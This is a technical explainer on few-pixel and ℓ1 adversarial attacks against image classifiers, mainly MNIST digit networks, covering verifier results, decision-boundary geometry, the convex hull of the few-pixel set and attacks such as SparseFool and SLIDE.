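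For that network, the share of exposed digits rises from 1% with one pixel to 11% with three, 21% with four and 29% with five. Describing few-pixel attacks as a single kind of weakness is misleading, because failures are rare when one pixel can change but common when five can.

FocusBranch proved 55 of the 94 digits safe at six pixels, so the median number of changed pixels needed to fool bcv2 is at least seven. An attack cannot establish a lower bound like this. σ-zero's median counts of 9 and 16 come from other networks, so comparing them with seven doesn't show how close σ-zero comes to the true minimum.

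These counts don't show how many critical pixels a digit has, because the verifier stops at the first one that changes the classification. It could count them by finishing all 784 one-pixel checks on every exposed digit.

### Larger networks and unresolved digits

An unresolved digit is one that the program couldn't decide in time, which isn't evidence that a flip exists. FocusBranch even skips a digit if it estimates that the proof would take more than twice the time limit, so it may leave some provable cases unresolved. On bfc1, a fully connected network, 46 of the 99 correctly classified digits are unresolved at six pixels, so the true share of exposed digits could be anywhere from 40% to 87%.

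A network can also become easier to verify without becoming much safer. Deng and colleagues retrained bfc1 against few-pixel attacks to make afc5. At five pixels, FocusBranch proved 47 digits safe for bfc1 and 61 for afc5, but the number of known flips barely changed, from 31 of 99 digits to 30 of 100. Most of the extra proofs therefore came from digits that FocusBranch could not resolve for bfc1, and the known flips give little sign that retraining removed weaknesses.

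The samples are small here too. With 10 to 27 exposed digits among 94, the uncertainty is about six to nine percentage points either way, and testing several networks on the same 100 digits doesn't remove it.

Network size is a more serious obstacle. The three smaller convolutional networks in the table have between 3,604 and 4,504 units. The largest MNIST network that Deng and colleagues tried, bcv4, has 34,688, and they tested it only on ten images at three pixels. The network classified nine of the images correctly, and FocusBranch proved eight of those safe, taking 13 minutes each on average with four high-end graphics processors. It ran out of time on the ninth after an hour.

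Judging by its layers, the network Shaham and colleagues attacked in 2015 has more than 20,000 units, so its size is closer to bcv4's than to bcv2's. A one-pixel proof for it should be feasible, since Calzone completed one-pixel proofs for ConvBig, which by elimination is bcv4. Exact rates at five pixels probably can't be computed yet.

Tighter bounds would help, and Deng and colleagues suggest combining them with FocusBranch. Other methods produce proofs for larger models by changing how the classifier reaches its answer, for example by having it label many copies of an image, each with most pixels hidden, and take a vote. Those proofs apply only to the modified classifier, so they don't establish whether changing a few pixels would fool the original network.

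## What single-pixel flips show about decision boundaries

A verifier can count the digits that one pixel can flip, but the count doesn't describe the decision boundary near them. The boundary is easier to describe if we treat each image as a point in a space with one axis per pixel. The allowed images then fill a 784-dimensional cube with sides of length 1.

Su and colleagues describe changing one pixel as moving the image along a line parallel to one axis. Changing t pixels moves it within a t-dimensional slice of the cube. A single-pixel attack therefore searches 784 line segments that all pass through the image. If a pixel is blank, the image is at one end of that pixel's segment.

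A flip shows that the boundary crosses at least one of these segments. It may cross the same segment twice, as in the earlier example where only values between 0.4 and 0.6 flipped the label. Since one pixel can change by at most 1, a flip also shows that the boundary lies within an ℓ2 distance of 1 from the image. Both conclusions hold whatever shape the boundary has.

Single-pixel flips are weaker evidence about the shape of decision boundaries. On CIFAR-10, Su and colleagues found that changing one pixel often made a network classify a cat as a dog but rarely as a car, and that for most pairs of classes, flips were about equally easy in both directions. Ships were an exception on one network, where many could be flipped to other classes but few other images could be flipped to the ship class. Su and colleagues suggest that a long, thin class region could cause this, because its images would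 all be close to an edge. The flips would also fit a wide region whose images happen to lie near one side.

### The distance to a flat boundary

If the boundary is flat, we can calculate an image's distance from it using only the margin and the margin's gradient. If m is the margin between the predicted class and one rival, and g is the gradient of that margin, then a change Δ to the image makes the margin m + ⟨g, Δ⟩. The image reaches the boundary when ⟨g, Δ⟩ = −m.

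A change of ℓ1 size r can lower the margin m by at most r‖g‖∞, so r must be at least m/‖g‖∞ to reach the boundary, and this is the ℓ1 distance. The same reasoning gives m/‖g‖₂ in ℓ2 and m/‖g‖₁ in ℓ∞, the step sizes in the recipe from *Learning with a Strong Adversary*. In the four-pixel example, the three distances are 0.9/2 = 0.45, 0.9/2.305 ≈ 0.39 and 0.9/3.75 = 0.24. The formulas ignore the limits on pixel values.

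Dividing the ℓ1 distance by the ℓ∞ distance gives ‖g‖₁/‖g‖∞. This ratio is how many times further one pixel must move than each pixel would if all of them moved together. In the example it is 3.75/2 = 1.875, which matches 0.45/0.24. For an MNIST digit it can range from 1, if only one pixel has a non-zero slope, to 784, if all the slopes have the same magnitude.

Suppose the ratio is 200 and one pixel has to go from 0 to 1 to reach the boundary. Moving every pixel by 0.005, just over one grey level, would also reach it. When the boundary is flat and the ratio is high, an image that one pixel can flip is therefore also vulnerable to tiny changes across the whole image, as long as enough pixels can move in their harmful directions.

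Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier explained adversarial examples as small changes to many inputs that add up to a large change in the output. Su and colleagues suggest that this accumulation may not be needed to explain why images are so sensitive, since changing one pixel can be enough. But the one-pixel changes were large, and both kinds of attack can exploit the same slopes in the network's output. In a convolutional network, one pixel also enters hundreds of sums in the first layer, so its effects can add up inside the network.

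### Whether the weakness sits in a few pixels

If one pixel accounted for most of an image's weakness, ‖g‖₁/‖g‖∞ would be close to 1. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) plots the magnitudes of the loss gradient's entries for 1,000 MNIST images, but doesn't report this ratio. It describes the magnitudes as fairly concentrated, which here means that they are close to one another in size, not that a few pixels dominate the gradient.

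On the one digit described in detail, the magnitudes lie between 0 and 0.002. This range doesn't determine the ratio, which is 784 times the mean magnitude divided by the largest. The ratio would be 392 if the mean were half the largest magnitude, and about 39 if it were a twentieth.

A digit with loss slopes this small can still be vulnerable, because when the network is confident, the loss barely changes at first even if the margin is shrinking quickly. If the wrong digits have a combined probability of 0.001 and one of them has nearly all of it, a loss slope of 0.002 corresponds to a margin slope of about 2.

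Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also tested how many slopes an attacker needs to know. They changed every pixel's value by 0.3, in the harmful direction for the 30% of pixels with the steepest slopes and in a random direction for the rest. This fooled an ordinarily trained MNIST network on about 70% of the images it had classified correctly. An attacker can therefore ignore many of the weaker slopes, but 30% of an MNIST image is 235 pixels, so the result doesn't show that changing a few pixels would be enough.

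Their own attack, SignHunter, is stronger evidence that the weakness is widespread. It needs only the loss, and it also moves every pixel by 0.3. It tries reversing the direction of the change across the whole image, then in each half, each quarter and so on, and keeps a reversal if the loss rises. It fooled the network on all 1,000 test digits after about 11 queries on average. By that point it has reversed only blocks of 98 pixels or more, so the attack usually works without singling out any pixel. However, moving all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a total change (ℓ1 size) of 235, compared with at most 1 for a single-pixel attack.

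Critical pixels can still be rare when many pixels have similar slopes. If the margin is 1 and every pixel can move by 1, a pixel with a slope of 1.01 is critical and one with a slope of 0.99 is not, although both can reduce the margin by almost the same amount. On the ten digits that Gopinath and colleagues searched, between 1 and 47 of the 784 pixels could flip the label alone. They then searched for pairs among the 39 highest-ranked pixels, and some of the pairs that flipped the label contained no pixel that could do so alone. A map of critical pixels therefore leaves out some pixels that matter when an attacker can change two.

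### Neighbouring pixels

In *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su tested whether the pixels next to a critical pixel are also vulnerable. They ran the evolutionary attack on 5,000 colour photographs from CIFAR-10, not digits, against two networks, LeNet and the much deeper ResNet. After each successful attack, they made the same colour change at a random pixel and, separately, at one of the eight pixels adjacent to the original.

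| Attack | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original one-pixel attack | 59% | 33% |
| Same change at an adjacent pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |
| Same change at a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |

The last two rows appear to be percentages of the successful attacks, of which there were 2,934 on LeNet and 1,638 on ResNet. An adjacent pixel worked seven to ten times as often as a random one, so position matters, but it doesn't always have to be exact. Vargas and Su conclude that the weak part is the receptive field, the patch of the image that a unit responds to, rather than the pixel or the unit. Their claim that nearby pixels are equally vulnerable is too strong, since about two thirds of the adjacent changes failed.

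In any convolutional network, changes to neighbouring pixels are likely to have somewhat similar effects. This is because moving a change by one pixel also moves its effects on the first layer's sums by one position, and pooling then removes some of that shift.

When changing one pixel flips a digit's classification, changing an adjacent pixel doesn't always do the same. Gopinath and colleagues tested a 2, a 3 and a 6, and their search found only one pixel in each that worked. Their network had layers of ten units and presumably no sliding windows, so this doesn't contradict the results on photographs. But it suggests that finding one critical pixel isn't enough to infer a weak patch around it in every kind of network.

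Vargas and Su also followed the changes through ResNet. For each convolutional layer, they subtracted the outputs for the altered image from those for the original, and mapped the largest or the average difference at each position. After a successful attack, the difference began in a small area and spread through the layers. In their main example, it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last map.

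Unsuccessful changes often spread just as far. One barely affected the last layer, but another had as strong an effect there as the successful attack, and it lowered the network's confidence in the right label from 99% to 52%. A third also spread strongly but lowered the confidence only from 100% to 99%. Vargas and Su then averaged the maps over 318 successful and 682 failed attacks and found similar patterns, except that the successes tended to be nearer the centre of the image. (Their printed formula for the average uses signed differences, so increases and decreases can cancel out.)

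Changing a pixel can have a large effect inside the network without flipping the label. To flip it, the change must lower the predicted class's score relative to another class's, and a map of how much the layers changed doesn't show whether this happens.

### Nearly flat boundaries

The distance formulas are useful for real networks only if their boundaries are nearly flat. According to *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), boundaries near natural images are flat in most directions and strongly curved in only a few. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, built a few-pixel attack on this assumption. It works as follows:

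1. Use an ℓ2 attack to find a nearby point on the boundary, and compute the gradient of the margin there. This gives a flat approximation of the boundary.
2. Move the pixel with the steepest slope until the image reaches the flat approximation or the pixel reaches its limit.
3. If the pixel reaches its limit first, leave it there and move the pixel with the next steepest slope. Continue until the image reaches the approximation.
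4. Run the network. If the label hasn't changed, start again from the altered image.

In the four-pixel example, SparseFool raises the second pixel from 0.7 to 1, which leaves a margin of 0.3, and then lowers the third from 1 to 0.7. These two changes put the image on the boundary and have a combined ℓ1 size of 0.6. Lowering the third pixel alone would also have worked, but it would have required a change of 0.9, so SparseFool finds the smaller total change and misses the single-pixel flip.

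SparseFool fooled a LeNet that had 99.14% accuracy on 99.93% of the 10,000 MNIST test images. It changed a median of 1.66% of the pixels, or about 13, while the saliency-map attack changed 4.85%, or about 38. Modas and colleagues also ran the evolutionary attack on 100 digits, allowing one more pixel each time it failed, and it needed 9.43%, or about 74. The order was reversed on CIFAR-10, where the evolutionary attack changed 0.15% of the pixels against one network and SparseFool changed 1.07%. The 74-pixel result therefore reflects how badly the evolutionary search suits digits more than how robust the digits are.

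SparseFool's success shows that a flat approximation is a good guide to the decision boundary, but not that the boundary is flat all the way to where a single-pixel change would cross it. Modas and colleagues expected one iteration of the algorithm to be enough, but in many cases it wasn't, which they attributed to boundaries being flat only locally.

A single-pixel attack depends on the decision boundary staying flat over an especially long distance. Suppose the nearest boundary point is 0.1 away in ℓ2 distance, and one pixel has to change by 1 to reach the same flat boundary. The two boundary points are then 0.995 apart. Changing the pixel moves the image along a line that meets the boundary at an angle of only about 6 degrees, so a slight tilt in the boundary can move the crossing point a long way or push it outside the valid pixel range.

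Limits on pixel values can make an attack fail even where the approximation is good. Modas and colleagues tested an earlier ℓ1 attack, which ignores these limits, against the VGG-16 network on ImageNet photographs. The attack fooled the network on almost every image by changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels. After they clipped the altered pixels to the allowed range, it fooled the network on only 13% of the images.

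Other studies of curvature reach different conclusions. *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (2023) reports that some studies find flat boundaries and others find sharply curved regions between classes. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) argues that a flat boundary can't fully explain how well a single change can fool a network on many images. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), networks with more curved boundaries tend to be more vulnerable, which would be surprising if flatness were the main cause of adversarial examples.

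The 2026 study leaves a large-scale analysis of networks with ReLU units, which replace negative sums with zero, to future work. Most of the MNIST networks discussed here use these units, so their boundaries consist of flat pieces that meet at angles, with a new piece wherever a unit switches on or off. In these networks, "nearly flat" means neighbouring pieces face almost the same way. Changing a pixel from 0 to 1 can switch many units, so the line it traces may meet the boundary at a different piece from the one the gradient describes.

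### Space cut by hyperplanes

In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argue that few-pixel attacks should exist even if the image is far from every boundary. They begin with a simplified classifier that divides the input space into cells with h flat boundaries, or hyperplanes, and gives each cell a label. Every image lies on the plus or minus side of each hyperplane, so a list of h signs identifies its cell.

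Each pixel also has a list of h signs, which are the signs of its weights in the h hyperplane equations. If the attacker raises the pixel's value far enough, its term outweighs everything else in each equation, and the image ends up in the cell with the same list of signs. The attacker can therefore reach a chosen cell by changing one pixel if that pixel's list matches the cell's. There are 2^h possible lists, so if the signs are random and balanced, a match is likely once the number of pixels exceeds 2^h.

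MNIST's 784 pixels exceed this threshold for nine hyperplanes (512 lists) but not for ten (1,024). With nine, the chance that at least one pixel matches a given list is about 78%. Changing two pixels makes the task much easier. Shamir and colleagues estimate that with 20 hyperplanes and a million cells, two changes usually suffice once there are more than about 250 inputs, while a single change needs about a million. The two-pixel estimate rests partly on simulations, in which pairs covered only about 35% of the possible lists at exactly 250 inputs, but coverage rose quickly as inputs were added.

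A neural network needs a different argument because its boundaries bend. Shamir and colleagues pick a second image that the network already gives the desired label, and trace how the ten scores change along a straight line from the original image to the second. They then choose ten pixels of the original and freeze the rest. The ten scores depend linearly on these pixels until a unit in the network switches on or off, so the attacker can normally solve for the pixel changes that move the scores along the traced path. After each switch, the attacker solves again. The attack may take thousands of steps, but it changes only those ten pixels.

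One way an attack can get stuck is that crossing the point where a unit switches can change the solution so that it leads straight back. An eleventh pixel gives the attacker more than one solution to choose from, so they can pick one that continues forward.

Shamir and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer of 256 units and 95.72% accuracy. They chose the 11 pixels that vary most across the training images. By changing only those pixels, they gave a handwritten 7 the same scores as an image of any other digit. Many of the randomised runs failed, but at least one succeeded for each of the other nine digits. The method found no successful changes when limited to ten pixels.

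The argument lets pixels take any value, a serious limitation for real images that Shamir and colleagues acknowledge. In the four-pixel example, lowering even the fourth pixel, whose weight is 0.25, by more than 3.6 flips the label, but this would take the pixel below −3.1. Without pixel limits, one pixel would fool a linear digit classifier on practically every image, because raising any pixel for which a rival digit has the largest weight would eventually flip the label. Within the limits, verifiers found that changing one pixel could flip the label of only 1% to 5% of the digits tested.

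The attack may also fail in two other ways. The attacker can solve for the pixel changes only if the ten scores can move independently. Shamir and colleagues point out that they almost always can if the matrix is random, but they can't in any region where fewer than ten hidden units are on. The attack's steps can also keep shrinking so that it never reaches its goal, and Shamir and colleagues leave open whether this can be ruled out.

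The figure of 11 pixels doesn't measure how many a flip requires, because the method reproduces all ten scores of another image, which is much harder than raising one other digit's score above that of the predicted digit. Carlini and Wagner's attack, on a different network, needed an average of 8.5 pixels for the easiest wrong label. The failure with ten pixels also doesn't prove that ten are too few, because another method or another set of ten might have worked.

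### Critical pixels and the pixels a network uses

A blank pixel can be critical even if it contributed nothing to the original label. In the four-pixel example, the first pixel has a value of 0, so it adds nothing to the margin whatever its weight. Changing its weight from 0.5 to −1 would leave the margin at 0.9, but raising the pixel to 1 would then lower the margin to −0.1 and flip the label. In Trencseni's example, a white dot on a blank pixel in the top row turned a 1 into a 3.

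A pixel can meet the definition of critical without the network relying on it. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan note that if a network already misclassifies an image, every pixel in it counts as critical, even if no pixel is changed.

Some critical pixels may instead be ones that training left almost unconstrained. In a fully connected first layer, the training update for a weight is proportional to the pixel's value, so if a pixel is blank (zero) in every training image, its weights keep their random starting values unless regularisation shrinks them. When an attacker turns that pixel white, those weights contribute to the network's calculation for the first time.

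In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir and Melamed (2021) propose a more general version of this idea. Natural images occupy a low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible images. In their account, training first brings the decision boundary close to this surface, then forms shallow dimples in the boundary so that each training image is on the correct side. A small step off the surface can then cross the boundary without making the image look like another class.

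Adding a lone white dot far from any stroke moves an image off the surface of training images, though by a large step. *Exploring Adversarial Examples* (2018) offers some support from a toy task that a small convolutional network solved perfectly. The images whose classification one pixel could flip were near the decision boundary, close to that surface but not on it. The information lost by overwriting the pixel didn't explain the flips.

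Vargas and Su suggest another possibility, that the changed pixel draws the network's attention away from the object, but they don't test it. Testing whether the network relies on a stroke would take a different experiment, such as blanking out the stroke's pixels and measuring how much the margin falls.

A digit that survives every single-pixel change may still be vulnerable to other attacks. The decision boundary doesn't cross any of the 784 line segments those changes trace, but the segments make up a tiny part of the cube of possible images. The verifiers' counts rose steeply as more pixels were free to change. Su and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where classes that were hard to attack with one pixel became much easier to attack with three or five.

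## How the few-pixel set and the ℓ1 ball fit together

Shaham and colleagues found their single-pixel flips with an attack that limits the ℓ1 size of a change, whereas a few-pixel verifier limits the number of changed pixels. The few-pixel set contains every image with values between 0 and 1 that differs from the original in at most t pixels. The ℓ1 ball of radius r contains every image whose absolute pixel changes add up to at most r.

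### Every few-pixel change fits inside an ℓ1 ball

A pixel between 0 and 1 can change by at most 1, so a change to t pixels has an ℓ1 size of at most t. The few-pixel set therefore lies inside the ℓ1 ball of radius t, and a proof that no image in the ball flips the label also rules out every t-pixel attack. For the same reason, an ℓ1 attacker limited to a change of size 5 can flip at least the 27 digits that five-pixel changes flip on the network bcv2.

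*Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) presents networks with some provable robustness in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ at once. To cover all single-pixel attacks on MNIST, an ℓ1 proof needs a radius of at least 1. A proof at radius 0.5 doesn't rule out that raising a blank pixel to 0.6 or 1 changes the label. Covering all t-pixel attacks requires a radius of at least t, because turning t blank pixels white has an ℓ1 size of exactly t.

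The radius also depends on the pixel scale. *Sparse Prediction with the k-Support Norm* (Argyriou, Foygel and Srebro, 2012) gives the general rule that the ℓ1 size is at most the ℓ0 size times the ℓ∞ size, and applies it to the coefficients of a prediction formula. On the normalised scale in Trencseni's code, one pixel can change by 3.24, so the ball needs a radius of 3.24t to contain every change to t pixels. If pixels could take any value, no radius would be large enough.

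An attack that searches the larger ℓ1 ball won't necessarily find more flips. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* reports results on the first 1,000 MNIST test images with an ℓ1 radius of 10. On a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, a gradient-based ℓ1 attack reduced accuracy to 61.8%, while the pointwise attack, which changes few pixels and doesn't use gradients, reduced it to 5.3%. All the flips that the pointwise attack found were inside the ℓ1 ball, so the gradient attack had missed most of them. This is likely because some of the network's first-layer filters act as thresholds, which makes the gradient a poor guide. On a network trained against ℓ1 attacks, the gradient attack was stronger, reducing accuracy to 74.6% compared with 89.1% for the pointwise attack. A failed ℓ1 attack is therefore no evidence that a network withstands few-pixel attacks,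 although a proof that no flips exist in the ℓ1 ball would be.

### Why the reverse fails

In the four-pixel example, the best single-pixel change moves the third pixel from 1 to 0 and lowers the margin by 1.0. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 1 can lower it further. According to *Mind the box*, the best ℓ1 step against a linear margin moves each pixel to its limit, starting with the steepest slope, until the budget runs out. The second pixel has the steepest slope, −2, but can rise by only 0.3, which lowers the margin by 0.6. Using the remaining 0.7 on the third pixel lowers the margin by another 0.7, for a total of 1.3.

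Suppose a larger constant raises the starting margin from 0.9 to 1.2. Every one-pixel change then leaves a margin of at least 0.2, so none of them flips the label. The ℓ1 step lowers the margin to −0.1 and flips the label. Robustness to any change of one pixel therefore doesn't imply robustness at an ℓ1 radius of 1.

The two attackers differ here because the second pixel is grey. Raising it from 0.7 to 1 uses the one-pixel attacker's only change, but it uses just 0.3 of the ℓ1 attacker's budget of 1, leaving 0.7.

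The ℓ1 attacker gains more when the image has more grey pixels. *Mind the box* calculates the average number of pixels that the best linear step changes when pixel values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This average is about 2.72 for a budget of 1, and more than twice the budget for the larger budgets in common use. A random pixel can change by 0.5 on average before reaching 0 or 1, so each unit of budget covers about two pixels. MNIST digits are mostly blank, so these averages overstate the number of pixels changed in a real digit.

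### The convex hull of the few-pixel set

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its members. ℓ1 balls are convex, but the few-pixel set normally isn't. For example, an attacker who may change only one pixel can turn either of two blank pixels white. The image halfway between those two results has both pixels at 0.5, so it differs from the original in two pixels and is outside the set.

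The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. For the few-pixel set, it consists of all weighted averages of images that differ from the original in at most t pixels. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen worked out exactly which images these are. They measure each pixel's change as a fraction of the room it had in the direction it moved. If the original value is xᵢ and the new one is yᵢ, the fraction is

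δᵢ = (yᵢ − xᵢ)/(1 − xᵢ) if the pixel rises, and δᵢ = (xᵢ − yᵢ)/xᵢ if it falls.

An unchanged pixel has a fraction of 0, and a pixel that has reached its limit has a fraction of 1. The theorem is that the hull contains exactly the images whose values all lie between 0 and 1 and whose fractions satisfy

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ₇₈₄ ≤ t.

The sum works like a pixel count that accepts parts of a pixel: a pixel that has used half its room counts as half a pixel. Related formulas are older. The lecture slides in Stanford University's *ℓ1-Norm Methods for Convex-Cardinality Problems* suggest the same scaled sum as a stand-in for the number of non-zero entries, provided that each entry can move both up and down. Argyriou and colleagues give the hull for entries that can move equally far in both directions. The 2025 theorem also covers pixels that start at a limit, as most MNIST pixels do. (For colour images,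 each pixel counts by whichever colour channel has used the largest fraction of its room.)

One half of the proof shows that every image in the hull satisfies the two conditions. An image in the few-pixel set has at most t non-zero fractions, none above 1, so their sum is at most t and the image satisfies both conditions. The images that satisfy both conditions form a convex set, and the hull is the smallest convex set that contains the few-pixel set, so the hull lies within that set.

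The other half of the proof uses corners, which are images that don't lie midway between two other images in the set. A closed, bounded convex set is the hull of its corners, so we only need to show that every corner of the theorem's set differs from the original in at most t pixels. Suppose some pixel in an image has changed, but by less than the maximum allowed for that pixel.

1. If the fractions add up to less than t, that pixel can move slightly either way without breaking a condition. The image is midway between the two results, so it isn't a corner.
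2. If the fractions add up to exactly t, a second pixel must also have used only part of its room, because t is a whole number. Raising one of the two fractions slightly and lowering the other by the same amount keeps the sum at t. Doing this both ways round gives two allowed images with the original image midway between them, so again it isn't a corner.

At a corner, then, every fraction is 0 or 1. Since they add up to at most t, at most t pixels have changed.

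### What the hull means for a linear margin

With a linear margin, averaging images averages their margins, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it. The lowest margin in the hull is therefore the lowest margin in the few-pixel set, so an attacker who may use the whole hull can't lower the margin any further than one who may change t pixels.

The ℓ1 step that lowered the margin by 1.3 lies outside the hull for t = 1 because it uses all of the second pixel's room and 0.7 of the third's, which adds up to 1.7. An attacker restricted to the hull could put a fraction f into the second pixel and 1 − f into the third. That would lower the margin by 0.6f + 1.0(1 − f), which reaches its maximum of 1.0 when f = 0.

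The hull lies within the ℓ1 ball of radius t. A pixel's change equals its fraction times its room, and the room is at most 1, so the sum of the changes can't exceed the sum of the fractions.

### Images with only black and white pixels

If every pixel in the original image is 0 or 1, each can move in only one direction, by at most 1. The fraction of the available room that a pixel uses then equals its absolute change, so the two sums are equal, and the convex hull of the few-pixel set is exactly the part of the ℓ1 ball of radius t that lies within the pixel limits. Against a linear margin, an attacker who may change t pixels is therefore as strong as an ℓ1 attacker with a budget of t.

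The four-pixel example shows this when its grey pixels are made black or white. Suppose the fourth pixel is 0. If the second pixel is 1, it can't be raised, and both attackers lower the margin by 1.0 by changing the third pixel. If the second pixel is 0, both lower the margin by 2.0 by raising that pixel to 1.

The few-pixel and ℓ1 attacks match only when the budget is a whole number. With a budget of 1.5, the ℓ1 attacker makes the best single-pixel change and half of the next best, which puts the result midway between the one-pixel and two-pixel attacks.

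The opposite extreme is an image with every pixel at 0.5, where each pixel can change by at most 0.5 in either direction. An ℓ1 radius of t is then enough to move 2t pixels all the way to black or white, and the part of the ball within the pixel limits is the convex hull of the images that differ from the original in at most 2t pixels. An ℓ1 radius of 5 therefore corresponds to five pixels on a purely black-and-white image and to ten on this uniformly grey one.

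MNIST digits are much closer to the black-and-white case, with greys mainly along the edges of strokes. A grey pixel gives the ℓ1 attacker an advantage only when it is among the t steepest pixels that can move in their harmful direction. If those t pixels all have room to move by 1, the attacker uses the whole budget on them, and the result is an ordinary t-pixel change.

### Why a bent network can break the equality

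The equality for black-and-white images relies on averages of images having average margins, which isn't true in general when the margin bends. Take two blank pixels with values a and b, and let

margin = 0.6 − a − b + 2 × max(0, a − 0.5) + 2 × max(0, b − 0.5).

If only one pixel changes, the margin falls to 0.1 when that pixel reaches 0.5, then climbs back to 0.6 as it approaches white, so no single-pixel change flips the label. Raising both pixels to 0.5 uses the same ℓ1 budget as turning one white, but it lowers the margin to −0.4 and flips the label. The image with two grey pixels is in the hull, midway between the two images with one white pixel, yet its margin is far below their 0.6.

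The bend here makes the margin fall and then recover, so it is lower at the midpoint than at the ends. If every bend made the margin fall faster instead, the midpoint would never be lower than the average of the ends, and the two attacks would still be equally strong. A trained network usually has bends of both kinds, so an ℓ1 attack can succeed where every t-pixel attack fails, even on a purely black-and-white digit.

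The same example shows a limit of proofs that use only linear bounds. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen point out that a linear function has the same lowest and highest values on the few-pixel set as on its hull. A proof that bounds all t-pixel changes to an image in one pass therefore covers the whole hull. If the hull contains a flip, such a proof must fail, even when no t-pixel change flips the label. This may partly explain why the top-t bound is often too weak for whole images.

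### Almost the same volume, but looser bounds

The theorem combines the limit on the sum of fractions with the pixel limits. The limit on the sum alone gives a larger shape, similar to an ℓ1 ball, in which one pixel may move up to t times its room. With t = 2, the third pixel in the example could go from 1 to −1.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen calculated both volumes. For k pixels, on a scale where the whole box of allowed images has a volume of 1, the larger shape has a volume of tᵏ/k!, whatever the image. The hull's volume is that number multiplied by

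1 − k(1 − 1/t)ᵏ + …,

where the remaining terms correct for images in which several pixels pass their limits at once. The second term comes from the tips of the shape, where one pixel has moved past its limit. That pixel has used more than 1 of the total t, so less than t − 1 is left for everything else. The tip has the same volume as the entire shape shrunk to (t − 1)/t of its width in every direction. For t = 5 and 784 pixels, this means multiplying by 0.8 a total of 784 times, which gives about 10⁻⁷⁶.

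All 784 tips together add less than 10⁻⁷³ of the hull's volume. With only four pixels and t = 2, the tips add a third of that volume. For t = 1 there are no tips, because fractions that add up to at most 1 can't include one greater than 1.

A linear function takes its lowest value at a corner, however little volume surrounds that corner. Leaving the tips on therefore hardly changes the volume, but it can greatly change the bound. In the four-pixel example, the largest possible drops in the margin are these:

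| Allowed changes | Largest drop, t = 1 | Largest drop, t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At most t pixels, within the pixel limits | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Convex hull of that set | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Fractions add up to at most t, no pixel limits | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| ℓ1 size at most t, within the pixel limits | 1.3 | 1.725 |
| ℓ1 size at most t, no pixel limits | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| All four pixels, within the pixel limits | 1.725 | 1.725 |

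The top-t bound gives the figures in the first two rows. On the ℓ1 ball, the bound is t times the largest drop, because the attacker can put the whole perturbation into the pixel with the largest drop. For t = 2, this bound is worse than the one from letting all four pixels change.

Real networks show the same effect. In Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's tests on random sets of pixels, the top-t bound proved far more sets safe than the bound with tips whenever t was above 1. Once more than four pixels could change, even the bound for the whole box did better than the bound with tips, even though the box is far larger. For 200 pixels and t = 5, it has about 10²³⁵ times the volume of the shape with tips. The verifier CoVerD also ran slower with the bound with tips than with the box bound.

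## Whether ℓ1 attacks need to concentrate on few pixels

An ℓ1 budget of 10 lets an attacker turn ten blank pixels white or raise a hundred blank pixels to 0.1. A single steepest-ascent step puts the whole change into one pixel. Practical ℓ1 attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one, so the final change can be concentrated in a few pixels or spread over many. If these attacks succeed only because of large changes to a few pixels, capping the change to each pixel should make them fail.

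### Repeating the one-pixel step

The usual way to search an ℓ1 ball is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats three operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current altered image.
2. Move the pixel with the steepest slope a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the total change now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest change within the budget, measured by ℓ2 distance.

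The third operation, the projection, shrinks every pixel's change by the same amount, stopping at zero. If three pixels have changed by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and the budget is 1, the projection subtracts 0.2 from each, which leaves 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Small changes disappear first, so fewer pixels stay changed.

Each iteration costs a forward and a backward pass but moves only one pixel, so 50 iterations can change at most 50 pixels.

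The attack can also stall. In the four-pixel example, a step of 0.3 raises the second pixel from 0.7 to 1 and lowers the margin from 0.9 to 0.3. That pixel still has the steepest slope, so the next iteration pushes it to 1.3, and clipping returns it to 1. This leaves the image unchanged, so every later iteration repeats the same step. The attack never changes the third pixel, even though doing so could flip the label.

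### Moving several pixels at once

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, designed an attack called SLIDE (sparse ℓ1 descent) to fix both problems. Each iteration works like this:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss.
2. Ignore any pixel that is already at 0 or 1 and would have to go further in the same direction.
3. Select the pixels whose slopes are at or above a chosen percentile in magnitude. On MNIST, the 99th percentile selects about eight pixels.
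4. Move all the selected pixels by the same distance, each in its harmful direction, so that the distances add up to the step size.
5. Project the total change onto the ℓ1 ball.

According to the gradient, this step is worse than the one-pixel step, because it raises the loss in proportion to the average of the selected slopes instead of the largest. It can still do better in practice, because a single pixel may not have room for the whole step. In the four-pixel example with a step size of 0.6, the one-pixel step would lower the margin by 1.2 if the second pixel could rise by the full 0.6. That pixel can rise by only 0.3, so the margin falls by 0.6. Moving the second and third pixels by 0.3 each lowers it by 0.9.

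Tramèr and Boneh ran SLIDE for up to 1,000 steps against ordinarily trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With a suitable percentile, SLIDE raised the loss far more than the one-pixel version. It also beat an earlier ℓ1 attack based on the Frank–Wolfe method, whose step size at iteration k is proportional to 1/k. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that this schedule gives the first few steps too much influence, so the attack ends up at a poor solution.

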